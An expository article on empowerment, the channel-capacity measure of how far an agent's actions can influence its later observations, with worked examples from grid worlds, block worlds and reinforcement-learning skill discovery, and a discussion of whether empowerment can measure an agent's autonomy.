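# Empowerment as a measure of agency, and whether it can tell agents of different autonomy apart

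## What empowerment is and how it is calculated

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes. Here, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and senses them, such as an animal, a robot, or a program moving through a simulated maze. If every available action leads to the same observation, the agent's empowerment is zero. If the agent can reliably produce eight observations that it can tell apart, its empowerment is three bits, because 2³ = 8. Empowerment is harder to calculate in the cases in between, where actions sometimes fail and some outcomes look alike.

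Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a utility function (a rule that ranks situations from worse to better) that would work for any organism or robot without being redesigned for each task. They noticed that an individual with more money, a higher rank in a chimpanzee troop or more legal moves in the board game Othello could do more different things. Empowerment expresses this as a number that depends only on the agent's sensors, its actuators (such as limbs or motors) and the surroundings that connect the two.

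The researchers who introduced empowerment did not offer it as a measure of agency. Later researchers used it that way, first with simple simulated agents and recently with agents built on language models. This use is open to doubt because a higher value might mean that an agent is more autonomous, or only that its environment or body offers more distinguishable outcomes. Which one it means depends on details of the definition.

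### The loop of action and observation

The definition of empowerment is based on a loop between an agent and the world, which Chen and Prokopenko (2024) describe in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*. The agent's sensors register the state of the world, perhaps with some noise. The sensor reading updates the agent's memory, and the agent uses a rule called the policy to select an action based on that memory. The action and the current state of the world together produce the next state, and the loop starts again.

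Two of these links, from world to sensor and from action to world, belong to the agent's body and its surroundings. The other two, memory and policy, make up its controller. Empowerment concerns only the path from an action through the world to a later observation, so the controller is not part of the calculation.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The measure uses three quantities from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

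Entropy is the average uncertainty about something before one looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how many bits knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

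I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Learning that a die shows an even number cuts the possible faces from six to three, so the die's parity and its face share exactly 1 bit of information. This quantity is the same whichever of the two variables is learned, so it doesn't indicate which one causes the other.

A channel turns an input x into an output y with fixed probabilities p(y | x). Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output across all possible choices of input probabilities. For example, a telegraph key with four reliable signals has a capacity of 2 bits per signal, even on a day when the clerk sends only one of them and so conveys no information.

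Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions A to its later observations O, starting from a given state s:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)

Here p(a) is a set of probabilities for the agent's actions, and the mutual information, written out, is

I(A; O | s) = Σ p(a) p(o | a, s) log₂ [ p(o | a, s) / p(o | s) ]

with the sum running over all actions and observations, and with p(o | s) standing for the overall probability of an observation once the actions have their probabilities. The term inside the logarithm compares how likely an observation is after one particular action with how likely it is in general. If no action shifts the odds of anything, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm 0.

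That is the one-step version. For n steps, a whole sequence of actions takes the place of the single action, and the observation is the one that follows the last of them:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | s)

The number n is the horizon. It is the analyst's choice, and the value can change with it.

When empowerment is calculated over more than one step, the agent can be open-loop, fixing all n actions in advance, or closed-loop, letting later actions depend on what it has observed so far. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first eight years of research, note that most work up to then was open-loop, since each sequence can then be treated as a single large action. They expected feedback to make little difference in most settings, though they cite an example where it raises empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation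 as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define a closed-loop version using directed information, a relative of mutual information that respects the order of events. As they point out, fixed sequences are among the behaviours this version maximises over, so feedback can never lower empowerment.

Empowerment depends on what the agent knows about the starting state s, as well as on the horizon. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, each with a lever and a lamp. The lamp lights when the lever goes left in the first room and right in the second. An agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that cannot tell the rooms apart has 0, because it has to average over them, and on average each lever position lights the lamp half the time. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that empowerment with no knowledge of the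 state is at most the average empowerment with partial knowledge, which is at most the average with full knowledge.

### Why the formula counts actions the agent may never take

The maximum in the formula ranges over every possible p(a), including ones that the agent would never adopt. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) explains that the aim is to measure the agent's potential influence, which requires disregarding how the agent actually behaves. The paper compares this to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, the body. A measure based on habits would give the same score to a man who never touches the working light switch beside him and a man in a room with no switch, even though only the first man could use one.

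Salge and colleagues also require that p(o | a) describe what happens when one intervenes to set the action, because an action and an outcome can be correlated through a common cause. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad creates mutual information between his umbrella and the wet pavement an hour later, although umbrellas do not bring rain. If he decided by coin toss, that mutual information would disappear. Probabilities estimated by watching the agent are enough only if one can rule out such common causes. When p(o | a) meets this requirement, the capacity depends only on the channel.

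So the probabilities that reach the maximum don't predict what an agent will do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising policy "a device for scoring the state". Even an agent that seeks high empowerment does not follow those probabilities. Salge and colleagues explain that such an agent works out what it could do from each place it might move to, goes to the best one, and need never use the options it finds there. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) takes this furthest by treating empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its environment. A real controller in that body may achieve less than the capacity, and the measure is not meant to score the controller's performance.

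A drawback is that two systems with the same body, in the same state, have the same empowerment by definition, no matter how different their controllers are.

### The two ceilings

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and a variable with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k. Empowerment is therefore at most log₂ of the number of actions or log₂ of the number of observations, whichever is smaller. Over n steps, the limit set by the actions rises to n times log₂ of the number of actions, while the limit set by the observations stays the same if only the final observation is counted.

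Either ceiling can reduce empowerment to zero. In the 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result, and conclude that it has no control whatsoever. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) reports an exact calculation for a small system that keeps changing state but has only one action available. Its empowerment is 0 at horizons of one, two and three steps.

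When every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can reach. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that empowerment over observations is limited by what the sensors can distinguish, and that it equals empowerment over the underlying states only if no two reachable end states look the same to the agent. Better sensors can therefore raise an agent's empowerment even when the world stays the same. Empowerment depends even more on sensing in continuous worlds. With perfectly precise actions and no noise, it can grow without limit, so one has to fix a resolution for the value to be meaningful, a point *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* also makes.

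### A button that works half the time

Counting actions and observations is not enough to calculate empowerment when the outcomes are noisy. Suppose pressing a lamp's only button lights it half the time, and it never lights otherwise. The agent has two actions, press and wait, and two observations, lit and dark. Each count caps empowerment at 1 bit, which is what a reliable switch would give.

Let x be the probability that the agent presses. The lamp is then lit with probability x/2. Write h(q) for the entropy of an event that has probability q. Before anyone knows the action, the uncertainty about the lamp is h(x/2). Once the action is known, waiting leaves no uncertainty and pressing leaves a full bit, so on average x bits remain. Subtracting,

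I(A; O) = h(x/2) − x

If the agent presses with probability 0.5, this gives h(0.25) − 0.5 = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. If it always presses, it gives h(0.5) − 1 = 0, because the lamp goes on and off at random regardless of any choice. The mutual information is highest where the slope of the curve, ½ log₂[(1 − x/2)/(x/2)] − 1, reaches zero. This happens at x = 0.4, when a dark lamp is four times as likely as a lit one. The agent's empowerment is the mutual information at that point, h(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits, or exactly log₂ 5 − 2. Engineers call this channel the Z-channel, and Imperial College London's *Information Theory Problem Sheet 3* (2009) has the same calculation as its first exercise.

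The best probability of pressing is a little below one half because each press adds some randomness that waiting does not.

The button's 0.322 bits can be read as a number of options by raising 2 to the power 0.322. This gives 1.25, so the button is equivalent to one and a quarter perfectly distinguishable options, compared with one for a dead button and two for a reliable switch. Strictly, the figure means that someone who used the button repeatedly to send messages, with a good code, could get about 0.322 bits per use through with as few errors as they liked. For a single press, it is an idealisation, as it is for any noisy channel.

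Chen and Prokopenko split the rest of the uncertainty into two parts. At the best probability, the action has an entropy of 0.971 bits and the lamp has an entropy of 0.722 bits. They share 0.322 bits, and only this shared part counts as empowerment. The remaining 0.649 bits of the action's entropy are choices that the agent cannot recover from the lamp, since a dark lamp might follow a press or a wait. The remaining 0.4 bits of the lamp's entropy are variation that the agent sees but did not cause.

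### Finding the best probabilities

With two actions one can use calculus. With more, the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts from some set of action probabilities, usually equal ones, and improves them round by round. In each round it works out, for every action, how far the observations which follow that action differ from the observations in general:

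d(a) = Σ p(o | a) log₂ [ p(o | a) / p(o) ]

It then multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Actions with a distinctive effect gain probability and actions that blend into the background lose it. (Salge and colleagues write the multiplier as an exponential, exp(d), which goes with natural logarithms.)

In one round for the button, press and wait start with probability 0.5 each, so the lamp is lit with probability 0.25 and dark with probability 0.75.

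- For press, d = ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.5 − 0.292 = 0.208.
- For wait, d = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415.

The average of the two, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.311, the mutual information at the starting point. The multipliers are 2^0.208 = 1.155 for press and 2^0.415 = 1.333 for wait. Multiplying each by its starting probability of one half gives 0.577 and 0.667, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new probabilities of 0.464 for press and 0.536 for wait. This raises the mutual information to 0.317 bits. A second round moves the probability of pressing to 0.441 and the mutual information to 0.320 bits, and further rounds approach 0.4 and 0.322 bits.

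The algorithm can stop once its probabilities are optimal. In *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024) state that this is the case exactly when every action in use has the same d, equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a larger d. At x = 0.4, both actions of the button have a d of 0.322, which confirms that x = 0.4 is optimal. They also prove that the algorithm quickly gets within any small fixed distance of the capacity, with an error that shrinks exponentially from round to round. Salge and colleagues warn that every action must start with a probability above zero, because the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a probability of zero never changes.

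A longer horizon can raise empowerment even when the agent and the button stay the same. Suppose that the lamp, once lit, stays lit, and that the agent has two steps before it looks. There are four sequences, but press-then-wait and wait-then-press have the same effect and count as one. The lamp ends up lit with probability 0 after no presses, 0.5 after one and 0.75 after two. Maximising over these gives an empowerment of 0.558 bits, compared with 0.322 for one step. The optimum presses twice about 43 per cent of the time and otherwise doesn't press at all. The stopping test also excludes the single press, which has a d of only 0.099. Two published values are therefore comparable only if their horizons match.

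A longer horizon also requires much more computation. With a horizon of n steps, the number of possible sequences is the number of actions raised to the power n. An agent with five actions and a horizon of ten steps therefore has 9,765,625 sequences, and each round of the algorithm has to process all of them. In the general case, exact calculation is therefore limited to small worlds with short horizons, and work on larger problems relies on shortcuts or estimates.

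### Whose probabilities, and which actions

The formula uses the effects of the actions, p(o | a), and the range of allowed choices, p(a). Each can come from more than one source, and *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) names the alternatives. That paper uses empowerment to grade agency, and Polani, one of the inventors of the measure, is a co-author.

If p(o | a) describes the true effects of the actions, the result is objective empowerment. If it describes what the agent believes the effects to be, the result is subjective empowerment. Someone who takes the half-working button for a reliable switch has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit and an objective one of 0.322. Someone who thinks the wire is cut has a subjective empowerment of 0 and, again, an objective one of 0.322. The better the beliefs, the closer the two values come. In small simulations a researcher can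 compute both. In a large and complicated environment the true probabilities are usually out of reach. (Klyubin and colleagues in 2008 used "subjective" for something else, namely the empowerment computed with only the information in the agent's own history of sensor readings. Nothing in that sense of the word requires the agent to be mistaken.)

The other distinction is whether p(a) can range over all action probabilities. Wilson and colleagues call this freedom the free choice assumption. With it, the formula gives potential empowerment, which is what the agent could do if it were free to choose any action, regardless of its goals. Without it, the formula gives actual empowerment, which includes only the actions that the agent's goals and policy would allow.

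An example of Polani's illustrates the difference between potential and actual empowerment. A footballer with the ball at his feet has high potential empowerment over where the ball goes next. In front of an open goal, he could still kick it anywhere, but he wants to score, which leaves him only one option. If he could place the ball in eight distinguishable directions (the number is only for illustration), his potential empowerment would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and his actual empowerment would be log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

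Since the two distinctions are independent of each other, there are four quantities. Take an agent at the half-working button that believes the button never fails and always wants the lamp lit, so that it always presses:

| Quantity | Effects of actions | Actions counted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective potential | as they are | press, wait | 0.322 bits |
| Subjective potential | as the agent believes | press, wait | 1 bit |
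| Objective actual | as they are | press only | 0 bits |
| Subjective actual | as the agent believes | press only | 0 bits |

All four describe the same agent at the same moment, and a paper that reported any one of them could fairly call it empowerment.

Actual empowerment is the least settled of these. When an agent's goals leave it several actions, researchers can use either the probabilities that maximise the result or those with which the agent actually chooses, and the results can differ. The second method leads to effective empowerment, which researchers have estimated from the recorded behaviour of language-model agents. Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure what the agent can really do, given both its errors and its preferences. They call this true empowerment but say they have no working definition of it. In their experiments they use subjective potential empowerment.

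The footballer example also shows a difficulty with using empowerment to measure agency. In front of the open goal, the footballer does exactly what he wants, for a reason he could state. Yet his actual empowerment falls to zero just when his action follows most plainly from his own aims. His potential empowerment stays the same, as it would if he had no aims at all.

### Three things that "agency" may mean

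Part of that difficulty is verbal, because people use "agency" for at least three properties.

One sense of agency is control over outcomes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines agency in this sense as making a difference. An agent makes a difference if it has at least two feasible ways of acting and the channel from these to the future of its environment has a capacity above zero.

Another is action from one's own beliefs and desires. Wilson and colleagues take this from the philosopher Donald Davidson and set three conditions. The action must be intentional, meaning that it rests on the agent's beliefs and desires. It must be rational, meaning that it follows from the agent's view of the world. And an observer must be able to explain it by those beliefs and desires. Someone who turns on the kitchen light because he is hungry and believes the fridge is in there meets all three conditions.

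The last is independence from outside direction, which is closest to the ordinary meaning of autonomy. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* describes autonomy as a system's capacity to govern itself by norms it defines internally. Wilson and colleagues trace philosophical accounts of autonomy to independence of action, and say that an action performed on behalf of someone else is not fully autonomous. They then treat autonomy and intentionality as roughly interchangeable. This seems hasty, because a soldier under orders can have beliefs, desires and good reasons for each thing he does and still take his direction from somebody else.

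An agent can have some of the three properties without the others. A prisoner may think for himself and act on his own reasons while having very few futures to choose from. A crane driver who follows a foreman's hand signals can rearrange much of a building site.

Empowerment by definition measures the first property, control over outcomes, and only for outcomes the agent can perceive. The formula has no term for desires or for where the agent's instructions come from. The subjective version uses the agent's beliefs about what its actions would do, but doesn't require the agent to act on them. Preferences affect the actual version, but they can only lower its value. Using empowerment to indicate either of the other two properties requires showing that it rises and falls with that property. Wilson and colleagues define agency in the second sense but grade it with a measure of the first, so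 their argument depends on such a link.

Even the narrower link between control and getting what one wants holds in only one direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person who might hold any one of N goals, each with its own distinct outcome. If she could attain every one of them with certainty, her empowerment must be at least log₂ N bits, because her actions must be able to produce N different outcomes. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that she can attain her goals. They construct cases in which the option with the most empowerment gives a person ever more influence over things irrelevant to any goal she might hold, while an option with far less empowerment would let her attain all of them.

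## The first grid worlds: one agent in different places

The idea of valuing control without regard to any goal came from a puzzle about evolution. A single wrong action can kill an animal, but populations are finite and often small, so selection has had few chances to breed in the right response to every situation. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, a companion to their first paper of 2005, Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that animals have some further guide. It would have to be local, meaning that an animal could work it out from the effects of its next few actions, and it would have to suit every species. Sugar concentration is a good local guide for a bacterium but useless to a chimpanzee looking for a mate. Klyubin and colleagues proposed control, as measured by empowerment, as a guide that could meet both requirements.

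They meant control that the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. The outcome doesn't have to be useful, either. Their example is an animal that lives in complete darkness, has eyes and can produce a flash. If evolution selected for empowerment, the animal would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

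### Counting cells

The experiments in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* used worlds simple enough to check by hand. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless square grid, where at each step it can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Its sensor reports its exact position and its actions never fail, so its empowerment is log₂ of the number of cells it can reach within the horizon.

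With a horizon of five steps, the agent has 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, most of which end in the same cell as some other sequence. Exactly 4k cells lie k steps away, so the number of cells within n steps, including the starting cell, is

1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1

For n = 5 this gives 61 cells, and log₂ 61 is about 5.93 bits. On an infinite empty grid all cells are alike, so empowerment is the same everywhere.

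In a large walled room, the same agent's empowerment depends on where it is. In the middle it can still reach 61 cells. In a corner only k + 1 cells lie k steps away, so it can reach 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 cells, which gives an empowerment of 4.39 bits. If walls leave only one free cell beside it, it can reach two cells, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

The agent has the same sensors, actuators, memory and policy in all three places, yet its empowerment ranges from 1 to 5.93 bits. Empowerment is therefore a property of the combined state of the agent and its surroundings. The formula includes the starting state, but readers can easily forget this dependence when a paper reports "the agent's empowerment" as a single number.

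Klyubin and colleagues calculated how an agent's empowerment varied across a maze of ten by ten cells. At a horizon of one step, it ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in a cell with no adjacent wall. At five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, or 46 cells. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. The researchers expected this relationship to fail if a predator entered. Once the predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect and empowerment is zero. A central cell next to the predator would therefore no longer have high empowerment.

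With a long enough horizon, empowerment is the same in every place. In their survey, Salge and colleagues consider an agent that looks 100 steps ahead in such a maze. It can get from any cell to any other in that many steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere, and the value depends only on the size of the maze.

Empowerment also depends on the state outside grid worlds. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of an agent that pushes a cart with a pole hinged on top left or right, and observes the pole's angle after ten pushes. When the cart and pole start at rest, empowerment is highest with the pole upright and drops to zero past a critical angle, because the pole will then fall whatever the agent does.

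### A box to push or to see

Adding a box to the endless grid allowed the researchers to vary the world and the sensor separately. The box occupies one cell. Either it is fixed, and an agent that walks into it stays where it was, or it is pushable, and the agent's move shifts it one cell onwards. The sensor reports either the agent's position alone or the positions of both agent and box. For each of the four combinations, Klyubin and colleagues calculated the five-step empowerment of every starting cell around the box:

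| | Agent does not perceive the box | Agent perceives the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

When a fixed box stands in the cell next to the agent, the agent can't reach that cell or the two furthest cells in the same direction, which now take six and seven steps. This leaves 58 cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 58 ≈ 5.86 bits. Perceiving the box doesn't change this value, because the agent can't move the box.

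A pushable box does not block the agent's movement. An agent that cannot perceive the box therefore has an empowerment of 5.93 bits everywhere, as it would in an empty grid. For an agent that can perceive the box, an outcome includes both its own position and the box's, so two routes to the same cell count as different outcomes if they leave the box in different places.

The maximum of 7.79 bits corresponds to 221 such pairs and occurs when the agent starts in the same cell as the box, which the model allows. The box stays where it was in 61 of these pairs. In 152, the agent has pushed it in a straight line, with 38 pairs for each direction. In the remaining eight, the agent has pushed it first one way and then at a right angle. Counting the same way for an agent that starts beside the box gives 179 pairs, or 7.48 bits.

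The comparison between the two pushable boxes matters most for using empowerment as a measure of agency. As Salge and colleagues point out, the agent's actions can produce the same states of the world in both cases. A bystander would see no difference, but the agent's sensor reading includes the box's position in only one case, which raises its empowerment by up to 1.86 bits.

An agent that cannot tell where the box went can hardly use it, so it seems right for a measure of usable control to exclude the box. This supports empowerment as a measure of control, but it is no reason to call the agent that perceives the box more autonomous, because the way it chooses its actions has not changed.

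### Better bodies for worse places

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a better place or by getting better sensors and actuators. Klyubin and colleagues studied the second option in their companion paper, on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre. The agent's sensor sampled the signal at up to 20 points around the agent and reported which point had the strongest signal. The sensor therefore had at most 20 different readings, which limited empowerment to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the arrangement of points that gave the highest four-step empowerment at each of six starting positions.

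At the source, the best sensor reached the limit of 4.32 bits. Twenty cells away along both axes, the best sensor the algorithm found gave only 2.81 bits. The agent scored lower there even with a sensor designed for its position, because four short steps hardly change the direction to a distant source.

The researchers then fixed the sensor at 16 possible readings and evolved the moves. With moves of at most four cells along each axis, empowerment was 4 bits near the source, the most that 16 readings allow, and 2.81 bits at the three positions furthest away. With longer jumps, it was 4 bits at all six positions. Longer jumps fully made up for a poor location, so one could not tell from the value alone whether an agent had a good location or a good body.

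### Averaging over states

The usual remedy for dependence on the state is to average. Salge and colleagues define average empowerment by weighting the empowerment of each state by the probability of that state:

Average empowerment = Σ p(s) E(s)

They suggest using average empowerment to compare organisms. One could let a population of simulated creatures evolve for some generations and see whether its average empowerment had gone up, or check whether a new sensor had raised it. The average is a reasonable choice for those questions because the researcher wants to measure differences between bodies.

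Average empowerment is less suited to comparing autonomy. Averaging removes the effect of where the agent starts, but not the effect of its world or body. With a horizon of five steps, the agent from the first experiment averages 5.93 bits on an endless empty grid and 1 bit in a closet of two cells. An agent on the endless grid that can only move left, move right or stay put can reach 11 cells from anywhere, so it averages 3.46 bits. Its average would be lower than that of the agent with five actions even if its policy were far more sophisticated.

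The researcher must also choose how to weight the states. The agent's habits don't affect the average if every state has the same weight, but they do if each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. Suppose one agent spends 90 per cent of its time in the middle of the large room and the rest in a corner, while another with the same body does the reverse. Weighted by visits, their averages are 5.78 and 4.55 bits. The value for a single state leaves out the agent's controller, and even this average can't show whether the controller determined where the agent went. An owner who kept the first agent in the middle on a lead would produce the same frequencies and the same average.

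### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

So far, the agent has been unable to change its surroundings. The objection might seem not to apply to an agent that can rebuild them, because any high empowerment could then result from its own actions.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) simulated such agents in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. An agent has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, take or place a block in any of the six adjacent positions, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. On each turn it takes the action that leads to the state with the highest estimated empowerment at a horizon of 15 steps. Only the agent's final location counts as the observation. There are 12¹⁵ possible action sequences, about 15 quadrillion, so the agent samples 1,000 at random and counts the different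 locations where they end.

The researchers gave this controller three bodies. One could climb a step one block high, one could not climb, and one could fly. Each started on top of five layers of earth in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, and acted for 1,000 turns. The climber dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. The flyer dug down and destroyed the blocks, which only got in its way. The non-climber usually stayed where it was, because it could not get back out of a hole. An observer could tell from the finished world how the agent moved, even though the controller was the same each time.

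The climber's estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, by which time it had settled at the top of its staircase. The researchers also calculated what the value would be if an agent with one of the other bodies stood in its place. In the climber's finished world, the climber had more empowerment than either of the others would have had, and the same was true of the flyer in its own world. The non-climber had low empowerment nearly everywhere, and the other two would have had more than it did even in the world it had shaped for itself.

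In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and touching a lava block killed the agent. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It had been given no penalty for dying or reward for crossing, but death reduces empowerment to zero, and each stage of building the bridge raised it a little. Salge and colleagues remark that an observer might think the agent had the goal of reaching the other side, although it was only comparing the states one action ahead. In a third experiment, lava slowly spread over the ground, and in about 50 trials every agent survived, on small islands, in covered tunnels or behind dams.

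These agents show that behaviour can cause high empowerment. The climber scored well at turn 1,000 because of what it had done in the preceding turns, but this history can't be inferred from the score. Salge and colleagues note that a second agent with a similar body could use the staircase and gain empowerment immediately, without placing any blocks. The two agents would have the same empowerment if they were at the same spot in the same state of the world.

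To credit the builder with a change in empowerment, one would have to compare it with the change that would have occurred if the agent had been absent or its controller had acted at random. Even this comparison would measure success at raising empowerment, the goal the researchers programmed into the controller. An agent with a different goal might lower its own empowerment just as skilfully. If it set out to wall itself in and succeeded, it would have reduced its own empowerment to zero bits.

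The non-climber's estimated empowerment includes underground locations that it could reach by digging but hardly ever visits, because digging would trap it. In practice, it moves among at most the nine locations on the surface. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure, sustainable empowerment, that would exclude the holes because it counts only states from which the agent could return to where it started.

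## Reinforcement-learning agents that estimate their own empowerment

The agents in the block world could simulate their actions and count the places where they ended up. A robot with a camera can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance what its actions will do, and it observes images, which have far too many possibilities to count.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Rewards from outside may be rare, so Mohamed and Rezende (2015) wanted a reward that the agent could work out for itself, and they chose empowerment. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* presents an estimate of empowerment that the agent can learn from experience.

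### Too many images to list

They give the running time of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm as proportional to Nᴷ × S², where N is the number of actions, K the horizon and S the number of states. With five actions, five steps and a maze of 400 cells, this comes to 500 million, which a computer can handle easily. But if the agent sees an image of 20 by 20 black or white pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 121 digits, and the algorithm would have to go through all of them. It also needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence of actions, which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings doesn't have.

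The agent could learn a model of its surroundings and use it to calculate its subjective empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende preferred to avoid this because accurate models are hard to learn. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes that modelling errors may also lead an agent that seeks empowerment to prefer states where its intervention increases uncertainty.

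### A lower bound from guessing the action

An agent can instead guess from the outcome which action caused it. If the guesses are good, the actions must have had distinguishable effects. A bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003 makes this relationship precise.

1. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so one can write it as the uncertainty about the action that disappears once the outcome is known: I(A; O | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | O, s). The agent can calculate the first term, since it sets its own action probabilities.

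2. The second term depends on p(a | o, s), the true probability that action a preceded outcome o. By the definition of entropy, I(A; O | s) = H(A | s) + E[log₂ p(a | o, s)], where E[…] is the average over actions and the outcomes that follow them.

3. The agent doesn't know p(a | o, s), so it trains a neural network, the decoder, to supply a substitute q(a | o, s). Adding and subtracting the decoder's term gives I(A; O | s) = H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | o, s)] + E[log₂ (p(a | o, s) / q(a | o, s))].

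4. The last term is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree. Leaving it out therefore gives a lower bound:

I(A; O | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | o, s)]

The gap between the two sides is exactly the decoder's error.

Suppose an agent has four actions, each with its own distinct outcome, and uses them equally often, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If the decoder always assigns the correct action a probability of 0.7, the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.7, or about 1.49 bits, which corresponds to 2.8 options instead of four. An untrained decoder that assigns each action a probability of 0.25 gives a bound of 0 bits. A decoder that has learned something false and assigns the correct action only 0.1 gives a bound of −1.32 bits, even though mutual information can't be negative.

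A poor estimator can therefore make an agent look weak. A second agent might have a perfect decoder but less control, so that its actions miss the intended outcome 7.7 per cent of the time and lead equally often to each of the other three. Its true empowerment is about 1.49 bits. Training the decoders further would distinguish the two agents, because the first agent's estimate could rise to 2 bits while the second's would stay at about 1.49.

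Mohamed and Rezende's method alternates between updating a decoder and updating a source. The decoder learns from past experience to predict a sequence of actions from the states at its start and end. The source, the network that sets the action probabilities, shifts towards sequences that the decoder predicts well. Neither update requires a list of states or a model of the surroundings, and the computation grows only linearly with the horizon.

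Another network learns to output a state's empowerment directly. Because it is trained to minimise squared error, its output can be too high or too low, so it approximates empowerment but is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### What the first agents did

Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in worlds small enough for exact calculation, with at most 400 states. Their agent worked from 20-by-20-pixel images at a horizon of five steps. Estimated empowerment was highest in the centre of a large room, at the point where the arms of a cross-shaped room met, and near both doors in a pair of rooms. The exact values had the same pattern. For the pair of rooms, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00, but R², which measures how closely the values themselves agree, was 0.90. This suggests that the estimates rose and fell with the exact values but were somewhat off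 in level or scale. Mohamed and Rezende accepted this because an agent that moves towards the highest value needs only the location of that value.

Later experiments used worlds with too many states to check the estimate exactly. In one, a locked door separated two rooms, and estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, then highest near the door. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent repeatedly took whichever of its nine possible actions led to the highest expected empowerment, and it walled itself off in a corridor. In a three-dimensional simulation, another agent learned to keep away from a predator.

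All of this was possible with neural networks in 2015, which showed that an agent could estimate and use empowerment without a list of states. The only evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from the small static worlds.

### From action sequences to skills

The 2015 method was open-loop, meaning that the agent carried out each action sequence to the end regardless of what happened on the way. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) introduces an environment in which this is a handicap. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard's. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that acts without observing the results soon loses track of which colour it is on.

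Exact open-loop empowerment in the square is very low and falls as the action sequences get longer, so an agent seeking it would stay in the corridor. An agent that looked before each move learned to reach different parts of the square safely. The low value comes from the definition of open-loop empowerment, which fixes all the actions in advance, so a better decoder wouldn't raise it.

Gregor and colleagues replaced sequences of actions with options, also called skills. A skill is a policy that selects actions based on what the agent observes and determines when to stop. The bound stays the same, except that the decoder now predicts which skill the agent was following. They trained an agent with 30 skills, each used equally often, in a grid world where the agent had a 20 per cent chance of being pushed randomly after each step. The reward for finishing a skill was log 30 plus the logarithm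 of the probability that the decoder gave to that skill. The agent could earn a high reward only if its skills ended in different places, and after training they did.

This became known as skill discovery. Many later methods reward the agent when a decoder can recover the skill from the whole path (see the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Kwon (2020) found in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that the second of Gregor and colleagues' two algorithms, which has no explicit list of skills, gives a biased reward when outcomes are random and settles on suboptimal solutions.

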